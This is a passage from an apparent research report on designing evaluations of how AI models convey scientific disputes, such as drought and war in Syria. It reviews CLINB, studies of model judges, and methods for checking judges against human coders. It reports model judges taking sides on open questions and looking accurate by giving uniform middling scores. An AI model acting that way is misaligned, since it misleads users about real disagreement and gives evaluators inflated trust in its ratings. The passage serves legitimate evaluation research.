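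An answer can also get a perfect score by leaving out disputes. If it covers only repression and unemployment, on which the documents agree, and omits the dispute over drought, it contains no conflicted claims. The evaluator should therefore also list the main disputes and count how many the answer reports. Like a simple pool average, the score also gives every document equal weight, so one blog post could turn a settled claim into a conflicted one. Choosing the pool carefully would prevent this.

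### The closest working model

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that comes closest to the test described here. Katharine Mach, who led the conflict panel, is a co-author. Its questions are ones people had asked a climate chatbot. Senior scientists classified 35.7% as answerable with high confidence, 35.1% as technically advanced and 29.2% as open, meaning researchers are actively debating them. The benchmark's six topics do not include armed conflict.

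For each question, people wrote at least three answers with help from a model, and the model wrote two more. Most of the writers were PhD students and postdocs in relevant fields, and some ran public workshops on climate science. They compared the answers in pairs and gave reasons for their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro used all this to draft a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer and what each range of marks requires. The senior scientists revised the draft, and a model judge then used the final rubric to compare answers by different models.

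The scientists were impressed by the drafts, but warned that they could inherit overconfidence from the published literature, where positive findings are over-represented. The drafts also needed to do more to challenge a question's premises. In research on war, a rubric drafted from journal articles might reward an answer for being sure that drought causes conflict, and might not penalise one that accepts a user's assumption that drought caused the war in Syria.

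When the team gave the judge the unrevised drafts, the models' scores hardly changed. Huebscher and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the scientists had made only minor improvements. But the overall scores are therefore a poor way to detect inherited overconfidence, because whatever the scientists corrected made no measurable difference to them.

Under CLINB's guidelines, models should convey uncertainty and mention significant contradicting evidence. The criteria that apply to every question cover tone, accuracy, specificity, completeness and sources, but none is devoted to uncertainty. Some individual rubrics do cover it. For a question about tools for measuring climate risk, for example, an answer earned 9 or 10 on one criterion for a sophisticated discussion of gaps in the data and limits of the models, and 5 or 6 for a brief generic remark about uncertainty. A rubric on Syria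 could similarly give full marks to an answer explaining that researchers doubt the link between migration and the protests, and half marks to one that only calls the evidence uncertain.

In that example, the judge preferred an answer that discussed uncertainty thoroughly, while the senior scientists preferred one that was clearer and better presented. The senior scientists disagreed with the judge less often than the larger group of experts did. The table shows the overall ratings, which work like chess ratings, so only the gaps between them matter.

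| Source of answers | Model judge | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| People helped by a weaker model | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, the judge would prefer GPT-5's answer to Claude's 52% of the time, but the experts would only 23% of the time. The team thinks the experts had become used to Gemini's style while writing answers with a Gemini model. To check, the senior scientists repeated 72 of the comparisons on which the judge and the experts had disagreed, and the team reports that the scientists sided with the judge.

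This is weak support for the judge. The scientists' ratings have margins of error of more than 100 points, wide enough to allow several rankings. The scientists had also revised the rubrics the judge used, so one would expect them to agree with it.

The ratings are also limited as a measure of flattening because they compare models only with one another. The judge ranked the models in a similar order on open questions and on the rest, which could happen whether all the models handled open questions well or all handled them badly. A test of flattening needs scores with a fixed meaning, such as the percentage of answers that mention a dispute.

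### Why model judges take sides

Choosing the better of two answers may be a bad task for a judge when the question is disputed. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that divide people, including 78 stories about causation. In one story, a man stops to help an injured stranger and is late to collect his son from school. A neighbour drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. Did the father cause his son's injury? For each story, at most 70% of the people who judged it gave the same answer.

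Each model first answered the questions and could choose "debatable" or a similar option. It then judged two short arguments for opposite answers, either by comparing them side by side or by scoring each one separately from 0 to 10. The table shows how often the models were neutral about the stories. A model acting as a judge counted as neutral if it declared a tie or gave both arguments the same score.

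| Model | Answering the question | Comparing two arguments | Scoring arguments separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22% | 3% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 2% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | under 1% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 0% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 6% | 50% |

All five models became far more decisive when they compared two arguments. Part of the reason may be that the task is to pick a winner. The judges' own leanings also seem to matter, because in debates between two models, a judge stayed about equally neutral no matter which models argued. The researchers also noticed that judges tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. A judge with that tendency might prefer an answer that dismisses the link between drought and war over one that reports the dispute.

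However, a judge can pick a winner without taking a side, because one argument can be better written even if the question is open. Equal scores also don't show that a judge understands the dispute. The judges gave most of the arguments high scores, which seem to reflect clear reasoning and presentation, whatever the conclusion. These models are also old, so the percentages may be different for current ones.

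In the same experiment, GPT-4o was neutral on 22% of the stories when it had a neutral option, but on only 3% when it didn't. People rarely offer a chatbot the option of calling something debatable, so the evaluator's questions should leave it out too.

A judge is safer to use on narrow tasks that do not require an opinion about drought. The evaluator can ask whether an answer states that researchers disagree about the role of drought, rather than which answer is fairer, and have the judge quote the sentence. A person can then check the quotation in seconds.

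### Checking the judge

Before relying on a model judge, the evaluator should compare its scores with those of human coders. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives an example of how to report this. Five experts scored a sample of the material the judge scored. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), the judge's agreement with the experts' combined labels ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, depending on what they were scoring. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91.

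This comparison can make the judge look better than it is, because combining several people's labels removes some of their individual errors. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer method, tested on ratings of computer code and descriptions of it. It compares each human rater with the median of the other raters, so that both people and the judge are compared with a combined label. By this standard, the best judges from three earlier studies all did worse than people overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

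A test of disputed science will have many items on which people disagree. These items need special care because a judge can look better than any person on them without reading the answers. Suppose three coders rate how well an answer reports a dispute and give it 1, 3 and 5 out of 5. A judge that gives every difficult answer a 3 will match the median exactly and will be closer to the coders, on average, than they are to one another.

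He and colleagues check for this by putting a person in the judge's place. They exclude one rater, use the remaining raters to decide which items are contested, and see whether the excluded rater also seems to do better than the others. In one of the three studies, the excluded rater showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo, so the advantage came from how the researchers had selected the items. He and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for items with high, partial and low agreement.

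Some disagreement among coders may be legitimate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater interprets the instructions. For example, coders could reasonably differ on whether "some scholars question this" counts as reporting the dispute over Syria. The evaluator can write a rule for such cases, or can let coders mark every rating they would defend and then accept any of those ratings from the judge.

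The evaluator can also test the judge on answers with known faults. One test is to delete only the sentence that mentions the dispute from a faithful answer about Syria, then give the judge both versions. The score for reported disagreement should fall, while the scores for causes and confidence should stay the same. Another useful test is an answer that links violence to wet years. The judge might share the preference for expected conclusions that Zeevi and colleagues found in Claude Opus 5, and record that the answer blames drought.
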